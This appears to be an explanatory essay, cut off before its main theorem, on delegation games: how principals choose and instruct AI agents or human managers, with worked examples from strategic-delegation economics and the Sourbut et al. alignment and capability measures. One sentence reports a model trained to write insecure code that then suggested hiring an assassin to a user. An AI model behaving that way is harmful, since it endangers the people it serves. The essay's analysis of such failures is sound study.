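# Delegation games: strategic analysis of the people who deploy AI agents

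## Treating the people behind AI agents as the players

In a delegation game, several people or organisations each hand a decision to an agent, and the agents then deal with one another. The agent may be an AI model that haggles over a used car, a program that bids in an auction, or a hired manager. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. An analyst using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can treat the agents as the players and ask how they will bargain or bid. The analyst can also treat the principals as the players and ask which agents they will pick and what they will tell them to do, given that the other side is picking too. This second approach predates modern AI, and it sometimes gives quite different answers from the first.

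### One game and the terms it needs

A game in the technical sense consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome, all things considered. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) write a game as a pair *G* = (*S*, *u*), where *S* is the set of all combinations of strategies and *u* contains one payoff function per player.

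The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example. Say Ana and Ben have agreed to swap datasets over the internet. Each can cooperate, by sending the real file, or defect, by sending junk. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the others do. If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her best reply in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, it is Ben's too. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player gains by changing only their own. This game has exactly one, in which both defect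 and each gets 1.

Both would rather have 3. Moving from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can make it alone. The definition does not depend on fairness. No Pareto improvement is possible from the cell where Ana gets 5 and Ben gets 0, because any change would leave Ana worse off. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe that better understanding or communication cannot solve the game, because both players already know everything relevant about it. The players lack commitment, which means a way to change what others do now by giving up the freedom to choose later.

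### Two levels

Now suppose Ana and Ben leave the swap to AI agents. The swap, with its table of payoffs, is the base game, and the agents make the moves in it. Ana and Ben play a different game, the principal-level game (many papers call it a meta-game). Their moves are to choose, instruct, train or pay an agent, to show it to the other side or keep it hidden, or to make the swap themselves.

Payoffs in the principal-level game depend on the outcome of the base game. If Ana picks agent *a* and Ben picks agent *b*, the two agents play the base game and produce an outcome *o*(*a*, *b*), and Ana's payoff is what that outcome is worth to her. The agents' own preferences, if they have any, may affect the outcome but do not count towards anyone's payoff.

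In the simplest version, the only instructions available are "cooperate" and "defect", and every agent obeys. If Ana writes "cooperate" and Ben writes "defect", her agent sends the real file and his sends junk, so she gets 0 and he gets 5. The other three combinations also give the same payoffs as in the original table, and "defect" is still the best instruction for both Ana and Ben. Analyzing the principals instead of the agents therefore adds nothing here. For the principal-level game to be different, something about this setup has to change.

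The players can change the kind of instruction they give. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the dilemma disappears if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, but remains if the commitment is unconditional. Suppose Ana can tell her agent to wait for Ben's file, check it, and send hers only if his is real, and Ben reads this instruction before he writes his own. Ben will cooperate, because "cooperate" now brings him 3 and "defect" brings him 1. Ana chooses the conditional instruction because it brings her 3 as well. A plain "defect" would bring her 1, since Ben would also defect, and a plain "cooperate" would bring her 0, since Ben would defect and get 5.

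It matters just as much that Ben can see the instruction. If it were hidden, the two could not settle on the conditional instruction for Ana and "cooperate" for Ben, because if Ben is going to cooperate anyway, Ana does better to switch to a plain "defect" and get 5. Ben can work this out, so he defects, and they each get 1 again. Visibility alone isn't enough in this game either. If Ana can only write "cooperate" or "defect", Ben's best reply to both is "defect", so seeing her instruction doesn't change his choice. In other games, a visible but unconditional commitment can help a player a lot, which is part of the reason firms may gain from hiring managers who do not share their owners' goals.

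Agents may also have goals that differ from their principals'. For example, an AI model might be trained to maximise the sum of both sides' payoffs. Cooperating gives a total of 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector, so the model always cooperates. If Ana and Ben can get only this model, each receives 3. But if a purely selfish model is also on sale, Ben gets 5 rather than 3 by buying it when Ana uses the generous model, and 1 rather than 0 when she uses the selfish one. Choosing a model is then a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the original game. At least in this example, whether generous agents are good for their principals depends on which other models the principals can buy.

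In the remaining case, one agent serves both sides. If Ana and Ben hand the swap to a single model that picks both moves together, neither can switch from "cooperate" to "defect" while the other's move stays fixed, except by withdrawing from the arrangement. Dafoe and colleagues list delegation to a trusted third party as one way to make commitments. A company whose model acts for many competing customers could be that third party, though whether the customers should trust it is a separate question.

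### Why move up a level, and what it costs

A player in a game needs payoffs, and people's payoffs are usually fairly clear. The principal ends up owning the car or losing the sale, and will still care about the money next week. The payoffs of AI models are much less clear. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists by Hadfield and Koh (2025), cites experiments in which language models behaved as if they were maximising expected utility, as economics textbooks assume a rational person does when choosing between gambles. But the survey warns against relabelling the humans in existing economic models as AI. It cites 2025 work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences which users can steer, and notes that few researchers have studied whether the models hold stable beliefs. It also describes a model that other researchers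 had trained to write insecure code, which then suggested hiring an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse, although nobody had trained it to do that. Developers optimise these systems for something, but, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

An analysis whose players are people can stay neutral on all this. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat humans as "the primary seat of agency" so that their arguments do not depend on an AI system having a point of view, and to keep attention on humans as accountable for what they delegate.

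Many principals are companies, and a company's sales department and its lawyers may want different things from the same negotiation. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder only if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person, and they leave when that holds as an open research question. Treating a firm as a single player is probably a tolerable simplification in most cases where firms send agents to bargain, and economists have long made the same simplification.

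The larger drawback is that, to find her best instruction, Ana has to know *o*(*a*, *b*), the outcome that each pair of agents would produce. This is trivial when the instructions are "cooperate" and "defect". But if she tells a language model to "get me a good price but keep the seller friendly", and it will deal with another language model, she has to forecast the outcome. Treating the principals as the players therefore turns doubts about what AI models want into doubts about whether principals can predict their own agents.

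A principal who reasons correctly about the game can still do badly if she misjudges her own agent, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose that, with probability *p*, Ana's agent forgets to check Ben's file and sends hers regardless. Ben still gets 3 by cooperating. By defecting he gets 5 when the agent forgets and 1 when it remembers, an average of 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 3 when *p* is above one half. If Ana believes her agent never forgets, while Ben has watched it and knows that *p* is 0.6, she will write the conditional instruction, he will defect, and she will average 0.4. She would have got 1 by telling her agent to defect unconditionally. Anthropic's trials of agent marketplaces offer some evidence that real principals misjudge their agents too.

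Critch and Krueger say that successful delegation relies on three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do, instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, and control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation. Ana's mistake was a failure of comprehension. Control is more awkward because it can conflict with commitment. If Ana can stop her agent from sending the file at the last moment, Ben has less reason to believe the conditional instruction he was shown. A safety engineer would want her to have that override, but in this game she may be better off if she lacks it and Ben knows that.

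### Where the idea comes from

In AI research, the two-level picture goes back at least to *Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994), a book about negotiation between computers that belong to different owners. It covers both how the machines interact and what the publisher's description calls "the society of designers". The designers are the strategic parties in this account. They have different goals, and each builds a machine to pursue their own. The rules for how the machines interact affect what each designer finds worth building.

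Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrated this with a telephone that collects bids from rival carriers for every long-distance call. If the cheapest bidder wins and receives its own bid, a carrier that could profitably carry the call for 18 cents a minute has a reason to ask for 21, in the hope that nobody else goes below 22. Each carrier will then pay programmers to build software that tries to guess its rivals' bids. If the cheapest bidder instead receives the second-lowest bid, a carrier's own bid affects whether it gets the call but not how much it is paid. It can then do no better than bid its true minimum, so it has no reason to build a devious bidder. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) made this a general requirement called stability. Once designers have settled on strategies, no company should have an incentive to rebuild its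 agents with different, manipulative ones.

Game theorists imagine a player who adopts complete rules of behaviour before the game begins and then follows them exactly. In the same paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought this a poor model of people but a good one of computers, because a computer does what its designer programmed in advance. That was reasonable for the software of the 1990s. It was also easy to assume that designers could foresee what their agents would do, because they could read the strategies they had written, but the owner of a trained language model cannot read its strategy in this way.

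Critch and Krueger classify the cases by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation, and one person with several assistants is single/multi. Multi/single delegation is several people relying on the same system, as when rival firms all consult one provider's model. Multi/multi delegation involves several people and several systems, and it includes Ana and Ben's case and most negotiations between AI agents.

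In the same year, Dafoe and colleagues distinguished "vertical" coordination problems, where a machine has one clear principal and must be made to do what that principal wants, from "horizontal" ones, where several principals have preferences that should all count. Research on AI alignment deals mostly with vertical problems. Ana's and Ben's agents are perfectly obedient, so they have no vertical problem, but their principals still end up with a payoff of 1 each when they could have had 3. Dafoe and colleagues also expected that, as AI improved, more of the cooperation would happen between machines rather than humans, for example between self-driving cars.

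This leaves open how a principal should respond to the agent that another principal has chosen. Sourbut and colleagues give the fullest formal account of how vertical and horizontal failures combine, but they say they do not focus on this question. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose the goals of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain over a surplus. They worry that the freedom to choose an agent's goals could start a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. How real that danger is depends on the setting, and we can largely judge it by answering three questions about the particular case.

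1. What can the principals choose? The options might be a single number, such as a reserve price, or a page of free text, or a choice between two companies' models, and they may include not delegating at all. Ana and Ben's prospects changed completely when a conditional instruction, or a selfish model, joined the list.
2. What can the others see? A principal might publish its agent's full code, or let slip only which model it uses, or reveal nothing until the agent starts to talk. It also matters whether the others have good reason to believe what they are shown, and whether they see it early enough to act on it.
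3. What does each principal know about its own agent? Some principals have written every line of it or watched it play hundreds of rounds. Others typed a paragraph into a chat window and hoped, and their opponents may know the agent better than they do.

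## Owners who hire managers with different goals

In the dataset swap, Ana gained nothing by showing Ben an unconditional instruction, because his best reply was to defect whatever it said. In many other games, the other side's best reply depends on what it expects Ana to do. She can then gain by delegating to an agent who will act differently than she would, as long as the other side knows this. Economists worked out this logic for human agents decades before language models could negotiate.

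### Binding oneself through an agent

A bargainer who cannot give way often does better than one who can. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes many ways to exploit this. For example, a house buyer might bet a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If losing the bet would cost him more than he could gain by buying at a higher price, the seller has to accept $16,000 or find another buyer.

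Agents can serve the same purpose. A principal can give an agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. One of Schelling's examples is a messenger who carries an offer so far from home that he cannot get new instructions before the deadline. A principal can also bring in an agent with different incentives. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company that makes the same threat has a reputation to protect for future cases, so the other driver has more reason to believe it.

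These tactics can backfire if both sides use them. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each able to sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If their prices are incompatible, there is no sale. A commitment only helps if the other side learns of it before making its own.

### Two firms and two managers

In the 1980s, economists applied the idea of an agent whose incentives differ from the principal's to competing firms: Vickers in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), Fershtman and Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). Fershtman and Judd's main model has two firms, each with an owner who cares only about profit. The owners choose their managers' contracts at the same time. The managers then learn both contracts and compete. The market is the base game, and the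 choice of contracts is the principal-level game.

Say both firms sell the same product, and each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's decision. If firm 1 makes *q*₁ units and firm 2 makes *q*₂, each firm's margin (the price minus the cost of making one unit) is 60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂.

Without managers, the owner of firm 1 chooses *q*₁ to maximise her profit, (60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁. Her best reply to any given *q*₂ is *q*₁ = (60 − *q*₂)/2, and the other owner's best reply has the same form. The two outputs are best replies to each other only when each firm makes 20 units, which is called the Cournot equilibrium. The margin is then 20 per unit, and each firm earns a profit of 400.

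Firm 1's owner would earn more if firm 2 produced less, and firm 2 would produce less if it expected firm 1 to produce more. If firm 1 were sure to produce 30 units, firm 2's best reply would be 15, and firm 1 would earn 450 at a margin of 15 per unit. But the owner can't bring this about just by announcing 30 units. If firm 2 believed her and settled on 15, her own best output would be 22.5, so firm 2 has no reason to believe her.

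She can solve this problem by hiring a manager who actually wants to make 30. Suppose his contract rewards him for the firm's profit plus 15 for every unit sold. He will maximise (75 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, so his best reply is (75 − *q*₂)/2. Firm 2's best reply is (60 − *q*₁)/2, so the firms produce 30 and 15 and earn profits of 450 and 225. The bonus need not make the manager more expensive, because the owner can lower his fixed salary until the job pays only what he could earn elsewhere.

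The owner of firm 2 can do the same thing, of course. Call the two bonuses *s*₁ and *s*₂. The managers' best replies now meet where firm 1 makes (60 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/3 units and the margin is (60 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)/3. Firm 1's profit is the product of the two:

(60 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)(60 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)/9

Firm 1's profit is largest when *s*₁ = 15 − *s*₂/4. If firm 2 pays no bonus, firm 1 should pay 15, as in the example. If both owners choose their best reply, both pay 12. Each firm then makes 24 units at a margin of 12 and earns 288.

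To see what kind of game the owners are in, suppose each can only choose between no bonus and a bonus of 12. Their profits, with firm 1's first, are:

| | Firm 2 pays no bonus | Firm 2 pays 12 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 pays no bonus** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Firm 1 pays 12 per unit** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whatever the other does. He earns 448 rather than 400 if the other doesn't pay it, and 288 rather than 256 if the other does. But when both pay it, each earns 288, less than the 400 each would earn if neither did. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though each manager does exactly what his owner designed the contract to make him do.

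Buyers benefit because total output rises from 40 to 48 units and the price falls by 8. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 352, while the firms' combined profit falls by only 224.

In Fershtman and Judd's version of the contract, managers maximise α times profit plus 1 − α times sales revenue. A manager with this contract acts as if a unit cost α*c* to make instead of its true cost *c*, which amounts to a bonus of (1 − α)*c* per unit. Their formula for two identical firms also gives a bonus of 12 in this example. If units cost less than 12 to make, α is negative, so the owner penalises the manager for profit at the margin, despite wanting only profit. An owner can also hire somebody already known to be aggressive instead of using an unusual contract. A user who declares a false goal to software does much the same thing.

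None of this applies to a monopolist, who has no rival to influence. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers' incentives approach pure profit as the number of firms grows. In the example, the equilibrium bonus would be about 5.3 with ten firms and about 0.6 with a hundred.

### Why price competition favours gentler managers

Aggression paid off because a firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less. When two firms instead set prices for similar but not identical products, a firm that expects its rival to charge more will usually charge more too. An owner therefore wants a manager who is visibly reluctant to undercut the rival.

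Suppose each firm sells 66 units, minus twice its own margin, plus its rival's margin. Owners who set prices themselves each choose a margin of 22, sell 44 units and earn 968. Now suppose each owner deducts 3 from her manager's reward for every unit he sells, which is the equilibrium contract here. Each manager then picks a margin of 24, sells 42 units and earns his owner 1,008. With full collusion, each firm would set a margin of 33 and earn 1,089, so the contracts move the owners part of the way to the collusive outcome without any agreement between them.

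Both firms gain even if only one owner does this. Her profit rises from 968 to about 972. Her rival, who can now charge a bit more without losing customers, earns about 1,004.

Sklivas also found that delegation makes the market look more like perfect competition when firms compete on quantity, and more like collusion when they compete on price. Fershtman and Judd's general rule is that an owner will distort her manager's incentives in whichever direction makes the opposing managers respond in a way that helps her. To find that direction, she has to understand the base game. If she hired an aggressive manager for price competition because aggression had worked in quantity competition, she would make herself worse off.

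### What visible contracts can achieve

The fall in each owner's profits from 400 to 288 depends on which contracts the owners can write. If demand is certain, an owner could order her manager to make 20 units. No bonus at the other firm can change what he does, so the other owner's best response is also to order 20 units. Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that this is another equilibrium, with profits of 400 each, and that owners with equal costs would prefer it.

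They defend the original result by arguing that real owners don't know what demand will be when they write the contract. Owners therefore want a manager who can respond to the market, which a fixed order would prevent. The rival owner can then influence how the manager uses that discretion.

Richer contracts can lead to still better outcomes for the owners. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique equilibrium of the game with delegates. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.) For the two quantity-setting firms, that includes making 15 units each and earning 450 each, the most they can earn if they share the market equally. Such contracts can therefore help principals cooperate, though in this example buyers would be worse off. The theorem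 only shows what suitable contracts could achieve, and it covers very lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones, so it gives little guidance on which outcome two particular owners will reach.

### Secret contracts

So far each manager has known what the other's contract rewards. Fershtman and Judd think this is reasonable because firms rarely change such contracts, so managers would learn each other's incentives over time. They add that every owner wants her manager's incentives to be common knowledge.

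A secret bonus would lower the profit of firm 1's owner. Suppose firm 2's manager can't see firm 1's contract and expects firm 1 to make 20 units, so he makes 20 himself. If the owner of firm 1 secretly pays the bonus of 15, her manager will make 27.5 units, the margin will be 12.5, and her profit will be about 344 instead of 400. Her profit falls because the bonus leads her manager to make too many units, while firm 2's manager doesn't cut his output in response.

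Bonuses of 12 are also no longer an equilibrium if contracts are secret. If both firms are expected to make 24 units, an owner who secretly drops the bonus will see her manager cut output to 18 and her profit rise from 288 to 324. The other owner has the same incentive. With secret contracts, the only equilibrium outcome is the original one, in which each firm makes 20 units and earns a profit of 400. In this game, both owners therefore earn more when contracts are secret.

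Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that this holds much more widely. He showed that secret contracts do not change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everybody knows that some contract exists which solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do what the principal wants. Secret contracts then have no effect on a game with only one equilibrium outcome. Katz thought that these conditions would typically fail. When they do, clauses that an owner writes purely to motivate a manager or share risk with him may also commit the owner in dealings with rivals. For example, if rivals can guess that an owner has had to protect a risk-averse manager against losses, they may expect the manager to take bolder risks, even though they have never seen the contract.

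Koçkesen and Ok (2002) argue in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that Katz's result creates severe difficulties for the duopoly models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, because outsiders cannot see the contracts in most real transactions. But they also found an important exception involving games where the players move in turn and the other side can see that a principal has hired an agent but not what the contract says.

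One example is a bargaining game in which a proposer makes a single offer to a responder. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

The responder can now hire a delegate for less than $4 in total. She can give him a tough contract, which pays him only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, or a weak contract, which pays him for accepting either offer. If the proposer can see the contract, the responder will choose the tough one and get the high offer.

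If the proposer sees only that there is a delegate, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires a tough delegate and receives the high offer. In the other, she hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any delegate was probably weak and make the low offer anyway. Koçkesen and Ok consider this assumption unreasonable because the responder would never hire a weak delegate, who would get her the same $1 that she could have had without paying him. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that he is tough.

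They prove a general version of this for cases where only one side can delegate and the cost is low enough. The principal will delegate if the original game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for her than the outcome without delegation and in which the other side acts sensibly at every point. This result doesn't apply to the duopoly model with simultaneous choices, because its equilibrium is unique. But if one firm chooses its output first, the second will usually benefit from hiring a manager under a secret contract.

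The argument relies on the other side drawing a fairly subtle inference, and it isn't clear that people do. Koçkesen and Ok mention a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy on a similar bargaining game, whose results did not fit any of the theories well. But the responders in that experiment had to use a delegate, so it did not test this argument. The inference also works only because hiring a delegate is optional and costs something. If AI agents are nearly free and everybody uses them for convenience, the presence of one will reveal much less about its instructions.

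### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

A visible contract can influence the other side only if the principal cannot change it after they have seen it. In the earlier example with the bonus of 15, firm 1 earns 450 by making 30 units. Once firm 2 has settled on 15 units, however, firm 1 would earn about 506 by making 22.5. The owner and her manager could therefore replace the contract with one that rewards profit alone and share the extra 56. If firm 2's manager expects them to do this, he will ignore the published contract and make 20 units.

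Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if a principal and an agent have the same information and can renegotiate at any time for free, delegation provides no commitment, whether or not the contract is visible. Even a modest renegotiation cost can change this. When the tough delegate in the bargaining game is about to reject a low offer, the responder would gain only $1 by changing his contract. If a new contract costs her $1 or more, she has no reason to change it, and the threat to reject is credible again.

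Differences in information can also hinder renegotiation. The main example in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* is a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. If the competitor enters, the firm would rather accommodate it than fight. To make fighting attractive, the firm signs a contract that requires it to pay a third party extra if it accommodates. The contract deters entry if it is permanent, but not if the firm and the third party can renegotiate without friction, because after entry both can gain by cancelling the penalty and splitting what the firm saves.

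In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, the firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but the third party does not. The third party therefore can't be sure how much a proposed change is worth to the firm, and may reject it. This protects some commitments, but a firm with high costs, which has the most to gain from accommodating, still cannot bind itself to fight.

Renegotiating a contract does not reduce its strategic value if the renegotiation ends before the other side has to act on the contract. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* models two firms that set quantities, whose owners can see and revise their contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. The owners can use these contracts to coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives them at least the profit from ordinary delegation. In the paper's numerical example, each owner's profit could be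 anywhere from 288 to 450.

Schelling had already noticed that the other side may try to persuade a third party to release someone from a commitment. In the house example, the seller could offer the holder of the bet a small payment to cancel it, since the holder would collect nothing if the house sold for $16,000. Schelling imagined that institutions might develop whose success depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. Nobody could then hope to persuade them to make an exception, because one concession would damage their whole business.

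An AI agent's instructions raise the same two problems. The other side has to see the instructions the agent is really following and be confident that the principal won't replace them before the deal closes. A private prompt to a language model solves neither problem, because the other side sees only the agent's messages and the principal can edit the prompt at any time. Publishing the agent's full code makes the instructions visible, but the principal could still swap in another agent afterwards. Programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single user can alter, come closer to solving both problems. Traders already delegate decisions to such programs, but the people who decide the order of transactions can sometimes read the traders' instructions first and trade against them.

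## Two self-driving cars: separating alignment failures from cooperation failures

In the 1980s models, owners deliberately hired managers whose goals differed from their own. People who use AI agents may get such agents by accident. Their agents may also get in each other's way, even if each one faithfully serves its own principal. A principal who sees only the bad result can't easily tell these two failures apart. Sourbut and colleagues built a model that separates them and puts an upper bound on the loss each can cause.

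### The cars and their passengers

In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, the beachfront. A car gets a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B, based on speed and comfort. If both cars take A, congestion costs each of them 3. If both take B, it costs each of them 2. Say the passengers are Ana and Ben. The cars' payoffs, with Ana's car first, are:

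| | Ben's car takes A | Ben's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Ana's car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If Ben's car takes A, Ana's car gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If Ben's car takes B, hers gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Route A is therefore the best choice for Ana's car either way, and the same is true for Ben's. In the only Nash equilibrium, both take A and average 3. They would average 4 if exactly one of them took B, but that car would get 2 instead of 3.

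The passengers value the same four outcomes differently:

| | Ben's car takes A | Ben's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Ana's car takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Ana and Ben both do best when her car takes the beachfront and his takes the autobahn, which would give them an average of 5. The cars' equilibrium gives them an average of 2.5, so their welfare regret, the gap between the best average they could reach and the one they get, is also 2.5.

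Suppose an engineer could fix only one problem. If she gave Ana's car Ana's preferences, it would take B whenever Ben's car took A, and the passengers would average 5. If she instead taught the cars to cooperate without changing their preferences, they could reach their own best average of 4 in two ways. Ana's car could take B, which gives the passengers an average of 5, or Ben's car could, which gives them only 3. Better cooperation might therefore remove all of the passengers' regret or just a fifth of it.

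A delegation game *D* = (*S*, *u*, *û*) adds the principals' payoff functions, *û*, to the agents' game (*S*, *u*). Sourbut and colleagues call (*S*, *û*) the "principal game", but only the agents move in it, so it is not the principal-level game.

### Measuring alignment and capability

The model has four measures, each between 0 and 1. Two concern individual agents, and two concern the agents as a group.

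**Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. We can't just subtract one payoff table from the other, because different numbers can represent the same preferences. If Ana's car doubled all its payoffs or added 10 to each, it would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift every payoff function to a common centre and divide it by its size. If *v*ᵢ and *v̂*ᵢ are the resulting functions for agent *i* and its principal, then individual alignment is

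IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖*v̂*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ‖

where the bars stand for a distance between the two functions. Identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0.

For Ana and her car, we can use the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs as the centre, and the largest gap in any outcome as the distance. Ana's payoffs run from 2 to 4, so we subtract 3 and divide by 1. Her car's payoffs run from 0 to 6, so we subtract 3 and divide by 3. In the column headings, her car's route comes first.

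| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana, rescaled** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Her car, rescaled** | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| **Gap** | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

The largest gap is 4/3, so her car's individual alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. The same calculation for Ben's car gives 5/6.

These scores depend on the choice of distance. Using the largest gap makes the arithmetic easy, but it can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not exactly opposite. For their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues avoided this problem by centring payoffs on their average and using Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared gaps. With that method, Ana's car scores about 0.24 and Ben's about 0.90. The ranking is the same, but scores based on different distances are not directly comparable.

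The measure also counts disagreements about outcomes that the agents would never reach. Sourbut and colleagues designed it this way to keep alignment separate from capability, which partly determines which outcomes the agents reach. But an agent could agree with its principal about thousands of irrelevant outcomes, disagree about the few realistic ones, and still get a high score.

An agent's **individual capability** is the share of its attainable payoff range that it secures, given what the others do. If Ben's car takes A, Ana's car can get anything from 2 to 3. An average of 2.9 is nine tenths of the way up that range, so its individual capability is 0.9. The reason for the shortfall doesn't matter. The car might sometimes choose at random, or lack the time to compare the routes properly.

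**Collective alignment** is how closely the players' preferences match one another. The measure compares each player's preferences with those of an imaginary player who cares only about the group's average payoff. It equals 1 minus the average distance between them, with more weight on players whose payoffs vary more. The two cars score 1/3 and their passengers, Ana and Ben, score 5/8, so the passengers agree with each other more than their cars do. Much of the conflict on the road comes from how the cars value the routes.

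**Collective capability** is based on the price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999 to measure how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. It compares the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium. It uses the worst equilibrium because a game may have several, and players can get stuck in a bad one even if they all want the same thing. For the cars, the best average is 4 and the only equilibrium gives 3, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 as a ratio, or 1 as a difference.

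Collective capability is the share of this loss that the agents manage to avoid. Let *W* be the agents' best possible average and *E* their average in the worst Nash equilibrium. Let *F* be the lowest average they could get if each secured only the share of its attainable payoff given by its individual capability. *F* can't be higher than *E*. If collective capability is CC, the agents average at least

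*F* + CC × (*W* − *E*)

If both cars are perfectly capable individually, *F* and *E* are both 3. A collective capability of 0.5 then guarantees them an average of 3.5, and a collective capability of 1 guarantees 4. The definition doesn't specify how the cars achieve this. They could use commitments, communication or social norms, for example.

The two capability measures are in some tension. A car with perfect individual capability always plays a best reply, which means taking A, but two cars with perfect collective capability can't both take A. The definitions are consistent only if individual capability describes how a car acts alone and collective capability describes what the cars can do together. Sourbut and colleagues seem to read them this way, because their method for estimating the measures needs observations of agents acting both alone and together.

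### Good agents and bad results

The four measures are mathematically independent, meaning that delegation games with the same values for any three of them can have any value from 0 to 1 for the fourth. Alignment depends on the payoff tables, while capability depends on how the agents play. We can change a car's individual alignment without affecting the other measures by changing only its passenger's preferences. To change collective alignment, we can give the cars new preferences, then adjust the passengers' preferences until each passenger is as closely aligned with their car as before.

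The two kinds of failure can still share a cause in practice. A company that tests its agents badly may well ship agents that both misread their users and negotiate poorly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which analyses losses from delegation to AI systems, argues that poor coordination between agents and principals' lack of information about them are not separate problems. That is compatible with independent measures, just as height and weight are measured separately even though tall people tend to be heavier.

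Because the measures are independent, the principals can do very badly even when some of the measures are perfect. In the dataset swap, the agents obeyed perfectly, but the principals averaged 1 instead of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, a loss of 40% of the range. If the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.9 and the payoff for mutual defection falls from 1 to 0.1, defecting is still each agent's best reply to anything the other does, but the loss grows to 96% of the range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such a game can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

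Giving the agents very similar preferences doesn't solve this either. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a version of the Traveller's Dilemma. In the usual version, two travellers each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets an extra $2 and the other loses $2. If both name 100, each gets $100, but either could get $101 by naming 99. The other would then do better with 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both name 2. The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, and their collective alignment is about 0.96 on the scale used for the cars, but they still lose 97% of the range.

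Perfect alignment and perfect capability guarantee the principals a Pareto-optimal result, but its average payoff can still be low. Suppose only one of the cars can charge, and a charge is worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Ana's car also values her charge at 4, but Ben's car values his at 10. Both cars are perfectly aligned, because multiplying a payoff function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. If they cooperate perfectly, they will maximise the total of their own payoffs and give the charge to Ben. Ana and Ben will then average 0.5, when they could have averaged 2 if Ana had got the charge.

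To achieve the best average, the agents must also weigh the principals in the same proportions as the welfare measure does. It isn't obvious where an AI agent's weights would come from. Sourbut and colleagues suggest in their appendix that they might come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which the agents can exchange different goods. They add that any efficient compromise between agents can be described by some set of weights. Two AI models that reach such a compromise are therefore weighing their principals in some way, even if nobody chose the weights.

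### Bounding the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem puts these pieces together. For *n* principals, in slightly simplified notation:

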